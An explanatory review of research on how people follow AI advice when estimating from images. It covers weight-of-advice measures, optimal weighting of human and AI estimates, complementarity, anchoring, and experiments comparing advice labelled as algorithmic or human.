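# When people follow AI advice in estimating from images: reliance, over-reliance and complementarity

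## What the tasks are and how following advice is measured

A person looks at a photograph of a crowd and guesses that it shows 200 people. An AI system estimates 300, and after seeing this the person changes the guess to 230. The person has moved 30 of the 100 between the first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. This is the usual measure of how far people follow advice when the answer is a number. A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it.

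People estimate from images when they judge how old a face is, what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, or how likely a shadow on a scan is to be cancer. When an AI's answer appears next to the image, researchers want to know how much it influences people's final answers and whether those answers improve. Psychologists were asking both questions about advice from other people long before researchers studied advice from AI, and most of the methods come from that older work.

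### The judge-advisor procedure and the weight of advice

In the judge-advisor procedure, a participant (the judge) gives an initial estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) used a typical version in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated the air distance between two European capitals in each of 60 trials. Each time, a student typed a distance, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7, saw an estimate supposedly made by an earlier participant, typed a final distance and rated their confidence again. A computer program actually generated the advice by raising or lowering the student's initial estimate by between 5% and 75%, which let the researchers control how far the advice was from that estimate.

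With both estimates on record, the arithmetic is short:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The formula works poorly when the first guess equals or nearly equals the advice. If the person had first guessed 300, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. If the AI had answered 202 and the person had moved from 200 to 210, the weight would be 5, which reflects the small gap more than any trust in the advice. Values below 0 (moving away from the advice) and above 1 (overshooting it) also occur, though Schultze and colleagues say they make up under 5% of cases. Many researchers, including Schultze and colleagues, clip these values to 0 or 1. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists estimating tumour-cell percentages, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn that clipping can pull the average towards the middle of the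 scale and hide how strongly people responded.

Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a normalised version, which they took from a study of corporate credit ratings by Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022), *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy*. It divides the distance the person moved by that same distance plus whatever distance remains between the final estimate and the advice:

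normalised weight = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The result always falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show which direction the estimate moved, because absolute distances have no sign. Here is how the versions treat five possible final estimates for the crowd photograph, with an initial estimate of 200 and advice of 300.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Clipped to 0–1 | Normalised |
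|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 230 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 340 | 1.40 | 1 | 0.78 |

Someone who moves away from the advice, to 170, gets a normalised weight of 0.19, the same as someone who moves towards it and stops at about 219. If the initial estimate equals the advice and the person changes their answer, the normalised weight is exactly 0.5, regardless of the size or direction of the change.

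Researchers can also fit a regression instead of calculating a ratio for each answer. The regression treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the initial estimate and the advice, and finds the weights that fit best. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, recommend a form that still allows each person their own weight. In image tasks, the person's initial estimates and the AI's advice tend to rise and fall together because both are based on the same picture. The more closely they track each other, the harder it is to separate their effects on the final estimate.

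*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports both average and fitted weights for the same data. The 69 participants forecast quantities for a city government, such as the number of applications to a grant programme, and in some rounds received a figure presented as the output of the city's own AI system. Averaging the individual weights gave 0.38 or 0.39, whichever small gaps the researchers left out and whether or not they clipped, so the textbook worry about unstable ratios was minor in these data. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds at once gave 0.65, a difference of more than a quarter of the scale. The fitted weight counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between initial estimate and advice, so a round with a gap of 100 counts a hundred times as much as one with a gap of 10. Readers rarely notice this choice of method, which also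 changed the order of the advisers. The city's AI had the highest fitted weight and the lowest average weight of the three sources tested, with a human expert at 0.55 and 0.44, although the uncertainty is too wide for either ranking to mean much.

The gap between the advice and a person's initial estimate also affects how much they adjust. Schultze and colleagues found that the weight of advice was low when the advice was very near, rose steeply as the gap widened, and then slowly declined. When the advice was only 5% away, students kept their initial estimate in about 80% of cases. Yet near advice raised their confidence the most. They had used it as confirmation, which the weight of advice does not measure. Average weights can therefore differ between two studies merely because the advice in one was closer to people's initial estimates.

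### Numbers, probabilities and categories

A crowd count has a true value that somebody could establish by counting heads, and the percentage of tumour cells in a sample can be checked by counting too. A probability can't be checked this way. Suppose a doctor gives a mole a 20% chance of being malignant, the AI says 60% and the doctor settles on 40%. The weight of advice is 0.5, by the same formula as before. But the mole is either malignant or it is not, so a single answer of 40% cannot be simply right or wrong. Only a long run of answers can show whether the doctor's probabilities are any good. One test is calibration, which means that about 40% of the moles to which the doctor gives 40% should prove malignant. The weight of advice also ignores where on the scale the doctor starts. If the advice is equally far away, going from 1% to 11% counts the same as going from 41% to 51%, though the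 first multiplies the risk by eleven.

When the answer is a category, such as malignant or benign, it can't move partway toward the AI's answer, so researchers count cases. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that agreement alone is a poor sign of reliance because it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. The switch rate avoids this problem by including only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, and measuring the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

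Suppose a person and an AI each sort the same 100 images into two categories. They agree on 70 and disagree on 30, and after seeing the AI's advice the person switches on 12 of the 30. The switch rate is 40%, so the person kept their own answer in most of the disagreements. Final agreement is 82%, which suggests more deference because it includes the 70 images on which they already agreed.

Counting how often people switch answers misses any effect of advice that is too small to change the answer, so some studies also measure confidence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, then made a binary prediction about that person and rated their own confidence on a seven-point scale, both before and after seeing an AI's prediction. A drop in confidence from 6 to 3 shows that the advice affected a participant even if they kept the same answer.

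Researchers can also turn a numerical estimate into a category by setting a threshold. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing of a sample requires that share. The threshold changes what counts as following advice. A pathologist who moves from 24% to 26% has switched, while one who moves from 30% to 90% has not. Rates of following based on categories are therefore not interchangeable with rates based on numbers, even within one experiment.

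### When following is too much or too little

Whether the person with the crowd photograph was right to move 30 of the 100 depends on how accurate the person and the AI each are over many photographs. One photograph proves little, because a poor adviser is sometimes lucky. If the photograph shows 320 people, the final estimate of 230 is off by 90 and the AI's is off by 20, so the person missed most of the improvement the advice offered. If it shows 190, the person was nearly right at the start and the advice did harm. Moving 0.3 of the way is too little for someone who is usually off by 60 and has an AI that is usually off by 10, and would be too much if those two figures were swapped. The weight on the advice that would leave the smallest error can be calculated from the size of each party's errors and how far those errors coincide.

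Over-reliance is following advice more than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance is following it less. Over-reliance is easiest to see when someone adopts wrong advice, and under-reliance when someone rejects correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Someone may trust a system and still check its advice, or distrust it and follow its advice to save time.

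The 100 images show why a single rate of following cannot separate the two faults. Suppose 60 of the 70 shared answers are correct, and among the 30 disagreements the AI is right on 20 and the person on 10. Alone, the person scores 70 and the AI 80. If the 12 switches are spread in proportion, 8 where the AI was right and 4 where it was wrong, the person adopts four errors, turns down twelve corrections, and ends with 74. If all 12 had been where the AI was right, the score would have been 82. The switch rate is 40% in both cases, but only in the second does the person show discrimination between good and bad advice, that is, accept advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

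Only the score of 82 shows complementarity, which means that person and AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. Beating the unaided person is much easier, and Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that studies often don't compare the pair with the AI on its own. They also split the gain into two parts. One comes from using the more accurate party's answer in each case, and the other from joint answers that are better than both. Yes-or-no questions leave hardly any room for the second part, because whenever person and AI disagree, one of them is already right. Numerical estimates leave plenty of room. If a crowd has 250 people, guesses of 200 and 300 are equally far off, and their midpoint is exactly right. Estimation tasks thus offer a chance of complementarity that sorting tasks mostly lack, so results from one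 don't automatically carry over to the other.

### Bias, anchoring and attitudes to algorithms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Researchers often count the cases in which a person was right at first and changed to the machine's wrong answer. That count needs to be compared with the change in overall accuracy, because a person who is right 70% of the time and always follows an AI that is right 95% of the time will adopt some wrong answers but still raise their accuracy to 95%.

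Anchoring is the pull of a number already seen on a later estimate. In a 1974 demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 said 25%, and those who saw 65 said 45%. The wheel carried no information, so any pull was a mistake. An AI's estimate usually does carry information, so sensible use of a decent adviser would produce the same systematic shift towards the AI's figure that Rosbach and colleagues treat as evidence of anchoring. The term also applies to people's own initial estimates, which Lee and colleagues found remained strong anchors when AI advice differed from them.

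Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, supports the objection with an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told them that the AI was 85% accurate and picked practice rounds to match. In the test rounds they reversed eight of its predictions, lowering its accuracy to 58%. Collins argues that participants who followed the AI acted reasonably given what they had been told, which seems right. They did follow it more than its real accuracy warranted, so "over-reliance" fairly describes the outcome, but calling it "bias" blames them for the experimenters' false information.

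Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm aversion means giving it less. Some writers use "aversion" only for people who rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A weight of 0.3 on an AI's estimate does not show either, since the same person might have given a human adviser's estimate 0.2 or 0.5. To test for a preference, a study must present identical advice, once labelled as coming from an algorithm and once as coming from a person. Liu and Sinchaisri's three sources do not meet this condition, because each advised on different tasks, in a fixed order.

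### Answering before or after seeing the advice

In the judge-advisor procedure, people answer before seeing the advice, which lets researchers calculate a weight or a switch for each person and each image. But people know they will get a second try and may not put much effort into the first. Liu and Sinchaisri countered this by making the initial forecast worth a quarter of each round's score. People may also improve just by thinking twice, so researchers need another group that answers twice without advice to show that the advice helped. Finally, people who have committed to a figure may defend it in a way they would not if they had seen the AI's answer from the start, as users of many working systems do.

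Designs that show the advice from the start are closer to such systems but reveal less about any one person, because without an initial estimate researchers can't calculate the weight of advice. As Collins points out about the Rastogi experiment, they can only observe when someone disagrees with the AI. Agreement could mean that the person weighed the advice and accepted it, never looked past it, or reached the same answer unaided. These designs can still show whether advice improves accuracy, by comparison with a group that sees none. They can also measure average influence if researchers show different advice to different people. Suppose half the participants see 300 beside the crowd photograph and half see 200, and their answers average 260 and 220. The advice differed by 100 and the answers by 40, so the average influence is 0.4. The averages could be the same whether everyone moved part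 of the way towards the advice or four in ten people adopted the AI's number outright. By the same calculation, the wheel of fortune had an influence of about 0.36 even though its number was meaningless, so an influence of that size is not evidence of good judgement.

Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists estimate every image without help, then estimate the same images two weeks later with the AI's figure on screen. This gave each pathologist a personal baseline without a fresh answer to defend. However, people who judge the same image twice rarely give the same figure, and the normalised weight counts any change as movement towards the AI. A pathologist who says 40% in the first session and 35% in the second, ignoring an AI that says 50%, gets a normalised weight of 0.25. The ordinary formula would give −0.5. Over many images, these random changes would tend to cancel out under the ordinary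 formula, but they accumulate under the normalised one, so some of what looks like reliance may be ordinary inconsistency.

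## How much weight an AI estimate deserves

Suppose a person and an AI each estimate the size of several hundred crowds from photographs. The person is typically off by 15 people and the AI by 10, and neither guesses too high or too low on average. Averaging the two estimates is usually better than adopting the AI's, because the person and the AI sometimes miss in opposite directions, and their errors then partly cancel.

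### The best weight for two imperfect estimates

The best weight depends on three numbers. The first two, h and a, are the typical sizes of the human's and the AI's errors, measured as root-mean-square errors (the square root of the average squared error). The third, r, is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is near 1 if the person and the AI almost always miss in the same direction, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if they tend to miss in opposite directions.

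If the person moves a share w of the way to the AI's answer, the average squared error of the final estimate is

(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at

w = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

With h = 15, a = 10 and r = 0.3, the best weight is 180/235, or about 0.77.

| Weight on the AI's estimate | Typical final error |
|---|---|
| 0 (person alone) | 15.0 |
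| 0.3 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 |
| 0.77 | 9.3 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 10.0 |

Someone who moves 0.3 of the way toward the AI's estimate cuts their error by more than a fifth, but would do better to copy the AI each time. Error is lowest at a weight of 0.77 and rises equally on either side, so only weights between about 0.53 and 1 beat the AI alone. A weight of 0.5 does slightly worse than copying the AI.

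### When the person's estimate still helps

The person's own estimate deserves some weight only if r is below a/h, which is 0.67 in the example. At a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives the AI's estimate a weight of 1.04, so the final answer should lie slightly past the AI's, on the side away from the person's. This is because when both miss in the same direction and the person misses by more, the person's answer gives some indication of which way the AI is wrong. Using it would reduce the error only from 10 to 9.99, so in practice the person adds nothing.

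An AI that keeps improving will eventually cross this limit. The example below assumes that the person's error stays at 15 and the correlation at 0.3.

| AI's error | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at weight 0.5 | Weight needed to beat the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.50 | 12.1 | 12.1 | above 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 9.3 | 10.2 | above 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 7.8 | 9.5 | above 0.74 |
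| 6 | 0.96 | 6.0 | 8.9 | above 0.91 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 8.5 | none |

A person who always averages their own estimate with the AI's becomes more accurate as the AI improves, but also falls further behind it. In the last row, their error is nearly double the AI's. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* concludes that if the AI is simply more accurate, people can improve by always following it, which raises the question of why they are involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

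The table holds the correlation fixed, which may overstate how much the person can add. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model both parties as drawing on a common pool of cues, and define the overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In the notation above, overlap is r × a/h, or 0.2 in the first example. They argue that it stays roughly constant while an AI improves by taking in more of the same kinds of information. If so, the correlation rises as the AI's error falls, and the person stops adding anything when that error reaches 6.7, rather than 4.5 as in the table, because the AI then has every cue the person has. In the model, someone with information the AI cannot get, such as from a conversation with the patient, always adds something, provided they combine their own estimate and the AI's perfectly.

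Most people don't, and Amin and colleagues concentrate on one common mistake, treating the AI's answer as independent of one's own. In the example, this means giving the AI a weight of 0.69, which raises the error only slightly, from 9.3 to 9.4. At a correlation of 0.6, the same weight gives an error of 10.4, worse than the AI alone. If the person were more accurate, with an error of 10 against the AI's 15, the same mistake would again give 10.4, so the advice would make the person's estimate worse. Amin and colleagues show that when less than half of the AI's information duplicates the person's, even a weak AI helps someone who makes this mistake. When more than half does, a weak AI hurts at first. In either case, an AI that improves enough does better alone than with the person, and they call automation inevitable unless people learn to use AI better.

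The model also assumes that the person knows how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, assume instead that the person is confident only that the AI's answers carry at least some information. If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, moving the person's estimate slightly towards the AI's is certain to help on average. If the errors are positively correlated, it is certain to help only if the AI is informative enough, and the person's own estimates noisy enough, to make up for the shared error.

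Byun and Wilder compared the errors in forecasts by people and by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the effect sizes of 43 social science experiments. On ForecastBench the ratio of the two error sizes was about 0.94. The correlation was above this limit, and their cautious way of combining the forecasts did not improve accuracy. The correlation was probably so high partly because a surprising outcome adds the same error to both forecasts. People and AI estimating from an image work from the same picture, with the same shadows and hidden faces, but they may process it quite differently.

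### Probabilities and categories

Averaging is not always the right way to combine probabilities. Amin and colleagues give the case of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, and their errors are independent. The chance of disease is about 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two. So a doctor who has flagged a patient and estimated 6.5% should raise that estimate to 83% on seeing that the AI's estimate is also 6.5%. The weight of advice is undefined in this case because the advice equals the doctor's initial estimate. If the AI had only read the same signs in the same scan, the doctor should keep the estimate at 6.5%.

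Two well-calibrated probabilities are thus not enough to determine the right answer. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg, shows that, outside restrictive conditions, no rule for combining calibrated predictions can guarantee yes-or-no classifications that are never less accurate than the best party's and sometimes more accurate. The rule needs information about how the parties' predictions are related.

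If an AI is more accurate than a person on yes-or-no questions, and the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with, the pair beats the AI if and only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they override it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and check it on seven sets of clinical decisions, in which clinicians answered before seeing the AI's advice. In the four sets where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, between 39% and 49% of overrides were right, and the pair never beat the AI. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, 59% to 83% of their overrides were right, and the pair beat both the AI and the clinicians alone.

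Across the four failures, clinicians overrode the AI too often. They kept a wrong answer against correct advice 1,339 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 169 times. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, but the counts suggest the opposite.

### Weights that change from image to image

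With a single weight, the AI's estimate counts equally on every photograph. Suppose half the photographs show crowds in daylight, where the person's typical error is 18 and the AI's is 6, and half show crowds at night, where the person's is 11 and the AI's is 13. The correlation between their errors is 0.3 in both halves. Over the whole set, the person and the AI have nearly the same typical errors as in the earlier example.

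| Policy | Typical error over all photographs |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.9 |
| AI alone | 10.1 |
| Best single weight (0.74) | 9.3 |
| Best weight for each kind (0.99 by day, 0.38 at night) | 8.0 |

Changing the weight with the lighting more than doubles the gain over the AI alone. To do this, the person has to know how accurate they and the AI each are on each kind of photograph, not just that the AI is better overall. Feedback on past cases can teach them this. On a single image, the person's confidence and any uncertainty the AI displays are useful if they track accuracy. The gap between the two answers doesn't change the best weight if errors follow a bell curve. But if the AI is usually close and occasionally wildly wrong, as when it counts empty stadium seats as people, a huge gap is a good reason to discount its answer.

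In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) work out how closely the weight given to each estimate has to follow its relative accuracy. In their example, doctors grading the severity of a disease are off by 0.75 grades on average and an algorithm by 0.5. The doctors give their own grades a weight of 0.75 for patients they grade more accurately than the algorithm does, and 0.25 for the rest. When relative accuracy differs moderately between the two groups of patients, the combined error is 0.53, still worse than the algorithm alone. When it differs more, the same weights give an error of 0.45. The larger the algorithm's overall advantage in accuracy, the more closely the weights must follow these differences.

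Donahue and colleagues also prove that a constant weight can never produce complementarity, but their proof averages the two parties' losses instead of their estimates, so opposite errors cannot cancel. The result applies to a person who picks one answer or the other each time, but not to someone who averages the two numbers, as the error of 9.3 from a single weight shows.

### The Bayesian model of Steyvers and colleagues

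In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model that combines a person's answer with an AI's, taking into account how sure each is. They used 1,200 photographs of objects and animals in 16 categories, each distorted at four levels of noise, and collected about 29,000 classifications from 145 people. Five image-recognition networks, all much weaker than current systems, classified the same images.

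In the model, the person and the AI each have a hidden score for every category. The true category tends to score higher than the rest, by a margin that represents the person's or the AI's ability. All the scores include random noise, which can be correlated between the person and the AI. The AI reports a probability for each of the 16 categories, but the person reports only a chosen category and low, medium or high confidence, so the model infers the person's hidden scores from those two responses. After fitting the model to images with known answers, the researchers used it to calculate the most probable category for new images.

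The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. The lower correlation between people and networks makes an AI useful as a second opinion. If those figures carried over to crowd estimates (the researchers' theoretical calculations use 0.33 for mixed pairs and 0.62 for two people), a person with a typical error of 15 would do better to consult an AI with an error of 19 than another equally accurate person.

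Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person and an AI together beat both a pair of people and a pair of AIs. This is usually a harder test than beating the better of the two alone, because adding a second person or a second AI tends to help too. Mixed pairs met it only when the gap in accuracy between the person and the AI fell within a narrow band. People did not always do better with AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the networks, than with another person. A lower correlation between the person and the AI widens the band, but even with no correlation the gap cannot be too large. Increasing the correlation reduces the mixed pair's accuracy as long as the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker party's ability to the stronger's. Numerical estimates have the same turning point, at r = a/h when the AI is better.

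The model also suggests how much it helps to know how confident the person and the AI are. On the noisiest images, combining their answers alone was right 63.6% of the time. Adding their confidence and correcting for each one's habitual mistakes raised this to 74.8%. The statistical model did all the combining and the participants never saw an AI's answer, so 74.8% is closer to an upper limit for people who weigh the advice themselves than a prediction of what they will achieve.

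### Combining answers or dividing the images

There are two ways to use the differences between a person and an AI. The person can look at the AI's answer on each image and decide how far to follow it, or some images can go to the AI and others to people. The first approach relies on people's ability to follow good advice more readily than bad, which Fügener, Walzner and Gupta call within-task complementarity in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*. The second relies on what they call between-task complementarity, which exists when people do relatively well on the images that the AI does poorly on.

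They derive a test for when advice is worth giving. It uses odds, so an accuracy of 75% becomes 3 to 1. A person with advice is more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI's odds divided by the person's unaided odds are smaller than the share of wrong advice the person ignores divided by the share of right advice they ignore. For someone who ignores 60% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice, the second ratio is 2. If that person is right 60% of the time unaided (odds of 1.5), they can improve on an AI that is less than 75% accurate. If the AI is more accurate than that, the person with advice does worse than the AI alone.

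Fügener and colleagues then ran simulations with data from an earlier experiment, in which people sorted 100 images into ten categories and the AI got 77 right. Compared with one unaided person per image, the AI alone gained 8.9 percentage points and people with advice gained 11.7. Dividing the work gained 19.5 points, with the AI judging the 64 images it was surest of, one person with advice judging each of another 16, and a group of people judging each of the remaining 20. This somewhat overstates the benefit of dividing the work, because it includes the benefit of having several people judge each hard image. The gain also depends on people and the AI finding different images hard. For participants who mostly found the same images hard as the AI did, dividing the work gained 9.1 points, slightly less than the 9.4 from the AI alone.

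Hemmer and colleagues traced such differences to two sources, information that only one party has and abilities that only one party has, and tested each in an experiment. In the first, people estimated house prices with advice from an AI that was off by $163,080 on average. When people and the AI had only the same table of facts about each house, the final estimates were off by an average of $160,095, an improvement that could have been due to chance. When people also saw a photograph that the AI lacked, the error fell to $148,009. The photograph gave people new information and reduced the average error of their unaided estimates from $251,282 to $200,510. Both effects are reasons to give the person's own estimate more weight.

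In the second experiment, people classified distorted images with help from either an ordinary AI or one that the researchers had trained to be right where people tend to err. The researchers chose 15 test images on which both AIs had the same error rate, 27%. People misclassified 25% of these images with the ordinary AI and 15% with the specially trained one. Over the full set of test images, the specially trained AI was less accurate, with an error rate of 34% against the ordinary AI's 27%. A less accurate AI can still be a better adviser if it errs on different images than people do.

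A good division of cases between people and AI can also go out of date. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy with practice. Giving each case to the rater or the AI according to confidence was still more accurate than using either alone, at 90.3%. But the best form of assistance no longer helped raters on the cases left to them, and showing them the AI's reasoning, judgements and confidence made them less accurate.

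### Is moving towards the AI an anchoring bias?

Calling a move towards an AI's estimate "anchoring bias" implies that people would have done better to resist it. That was true of the wheel of fortune, which gave random numbers. But for the crowd photographs, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.77, so a person who moves only 0.3 of the way towards it moves too little. Some AI estimates deserve no weight. For example, if a person is typically off by 15 and an AI by 30, the best weight on the AI's estimate falls to zero when the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5.

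Collins also objects to the label "anchoring bias" in a second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, again on predicting whether students would pass a class. The researchers left three useful facts about each student out of the AI's training data but showed them to the participants. They again told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, when it was right about 60% of the time. Participants with AI advice did worse than unaided participants on cases where the AI was wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues took as a sign of anchoring bias. Collins replies that only people who ignored the AI completely could have avoided such a loss, and that the same participants did better than unaided ones where the AI was right. The measures meant to reduce anchoring made people follow the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. In signal detection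 terms, they became less willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when to follow it.

Collins thinks people more often move too little toward advice than too much. He reanalysed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which some participants chose to use a statistical model's forecasts and could then alter them. In one group the changes made no difference on average, and in another they increased the error.

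People who follow informative advice may still be biased. They may move toward any number on the screen and end up near the best weight only because the AI happens to be good. Researchers can test for this by making the advice worse, truthfully telling people so or letting them discover it through feedback, and checking whether they give it less weight. If the AI's typical error rose from 10 to 40, with everything else in the crowd example unchanged, the best weight would fall from 0.77 to 0.03. A person who moved 0.4 of the way toward the advice in both cases would be under-relying on the good AI and over-relying on the bad one. This failure to adjust would be good evidence of a bias, even though the person's average weight across the two cases would look sensible.

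## Experiments comparing advice labelled as AI with advice labelled as human

Experiments that give people identical advice on visual tasks, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, mostly find that lay people rely more on the advice labelled as AI. This effect, called algorithm appreciation, is usually modest, and some recent experiments have found hardly any difference.

### Counting crowds

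*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) describes three experiments in which about 1,500 people, recruited online, estimated the size of crowds. Each participant saw ten photographs of between 15 and 5,000 people. Five were hard, and the other five were easier because each showed an enlarged quarter of a hard one. For each photograph, the participant guessed the number of people, saw a count that supposedly came from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people, and guessed again.

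In the first experiment, each of the 530 participants saw only one of the two labels, and the advice was always the true count. The algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by 0.108. They also gave advice 0.150 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. The label's effect was 0.036 larger on hard photographs. This difference was between 0.035 and 0.038 in all three experiments, so it is probably real, though small. For someone whose first guess is 1,000 people short, it adds another 35 to 38 people to the revised estimate.

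In the second experiment, 514 people saw each label on five photographs, and the algorithm label raised the weight they gave the advice by 0.069 on average. Bogert and colleagues conclude that this increase came entirely from the hard photographs, because the effect on easy ones was only 0.027, which was not distinguishable from zero. But the 0.027 seems to come from a model in which the label's effect also depends on how accurate the initial estimate was, so it would apply only to the least accurate estimates. For estimates of average accuracy, the same model gives about 0.05 on easy photographs and 0.09 on hard ones, which fits the overall figure of 0.069. The algorithm label therefore probably led people to give the advice more weight on both easy and hard photographs.

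### Correct advice and doubled advice

The first two experiments by Bogert and colleagues give little reason for their closing warning that people are likely to rely on algorithms for hard problems, which could lead to complacency and biased decisions. The advice was always the true count, so any weight below 1 was under-reliance. Suppose a crowd has 1,000 people and someone first guesses 600. With a weight of 0.4 on the advice, they finish at 760, and the algorithm label's extra 0.108 raises this to about 803. The label made people more accurate, and so did the extra weight they gave to advice on hard photographs.

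In the first experiment, participants whose advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm may have become complacent. Over all ten photographs, they were more confident in their initial estimates than the other group and spent less time on them, although those estimates were no more accurate. On the first photograph, before any advice had appeared, the two groups were about equally confident and took about the same time.

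The third experiment is a better test because the advice was the true count for half the photographs and double the true count for the rest. The table, calculated from the effects Bogert and colleagues report, shows how much more weight people gave to true counts than to doubled ones.

| Photographs | Extra weight on true counts, crowd label | Extra weight on true counts, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
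| Easy | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Hard | −0.03 | 0.00 |

On easy photographs, people distinguished somewhat between good and bad advice. Someone who can see about 40 people has reason to doubt a count of 80. On hard photographs, they gave doubled counts about as much weight as true ones, presumably because 6,000 looks as plausible as 3,000 when nobody can count that many faces. People also relied on advice most on hard photographs in the first experiment.

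Doubling the count reduced the weight people gave the algorithm's advice by 0.15 on easy photographs, compared with 0.11 for the crowd's. Bogert and colleagues describe this as a harsher penalty for algorithms. But the algorithm's advice had more weight to begin with, and by the same coefficients its doubled counts still received at least 0.06 more weight than the crowd's on easy photographs and 0.10 more on hard ones. The algorithm label therefore increased reliance on wrong advice as well as right advice, though the paper's abstract can give the impression that people ignored the algorithm's bad advice more than the crowd's.

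These weights don't measure how much accuracy people lost, because advice that is double the true count can still improve an estimate. Someone who guesses 500 for a crowd of 1,000 and then sees advice of 2,000 would reach the true count by moving a third of the way toward the advice.

### Guessing a man's weight

Two years earlier, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had found a similar preference in *Algorithm appreciation*, using a single photograph. Their 202 participants guessed the weight of the man in it, saw advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. The advice was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study. One group read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates, and the other read that it was the average of past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were more or less true. The average weight of advice was 0.45 in the first group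 and 0.30 in the second, so the algorithm label made people move 50% further toward the advice.

Logg and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 154 people at a university, this time attributing the human advice to one other participant. The weights were 0.50 for the algorithm and 0.35 for the person. Another group could choose which adviser to hear from, and 39 of the 52 chose the algorithm.

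They also ran a larger experiment in which 671 people made a visual estimate, and compared the weight people gave to advice with the weight they should have given it. Some participants received the guess of one person picked at random from a pool of 314, and others received the output of an algorithm based on all 314. A single guess from someone equally able should get a weight of about 0.5, while an average of 314 guesses should get nearly all the weight. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm (0.34) than to the person (0.24), but they fell short of the best weight by 0.66 with the algorithm and by only 0.26 with the person. Algorithm appreciation and under-reliance can therefore occur together, and comparing labels alone cannot show whether people rely on algorithms too much.

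The preference was weaker or absent among professionals. Logg and colleagues gave 70 people who worked in US national security the same photograph and three forecasting questions about business and politics. Across the four tasks, these professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, whereas 301 lay people gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as human. The professionals who received algorithmic advice were less accurate on the forecasts than lay people who received the same advice.

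### Does difficulty make people rely more on advice?

Logg and colleagues asked participants how hard it had been to judge the man's weight, and found no connection between their answers and the weight of advice under either label. This need not contradict the crowd-counting results, because the two teams measured different things. Bogert and colleagues compared hard and easy photographs judged by the same person. Logg and colleagues had only one photograph, so they could compare only people who found it hard with people who found it easy. Someone may rely more on advice for a crowd of 4,000 than for a crowd of 40, whether or not they tend to call tasks difficult. With about 100 people under each label, the study could also have missed a weak connection.

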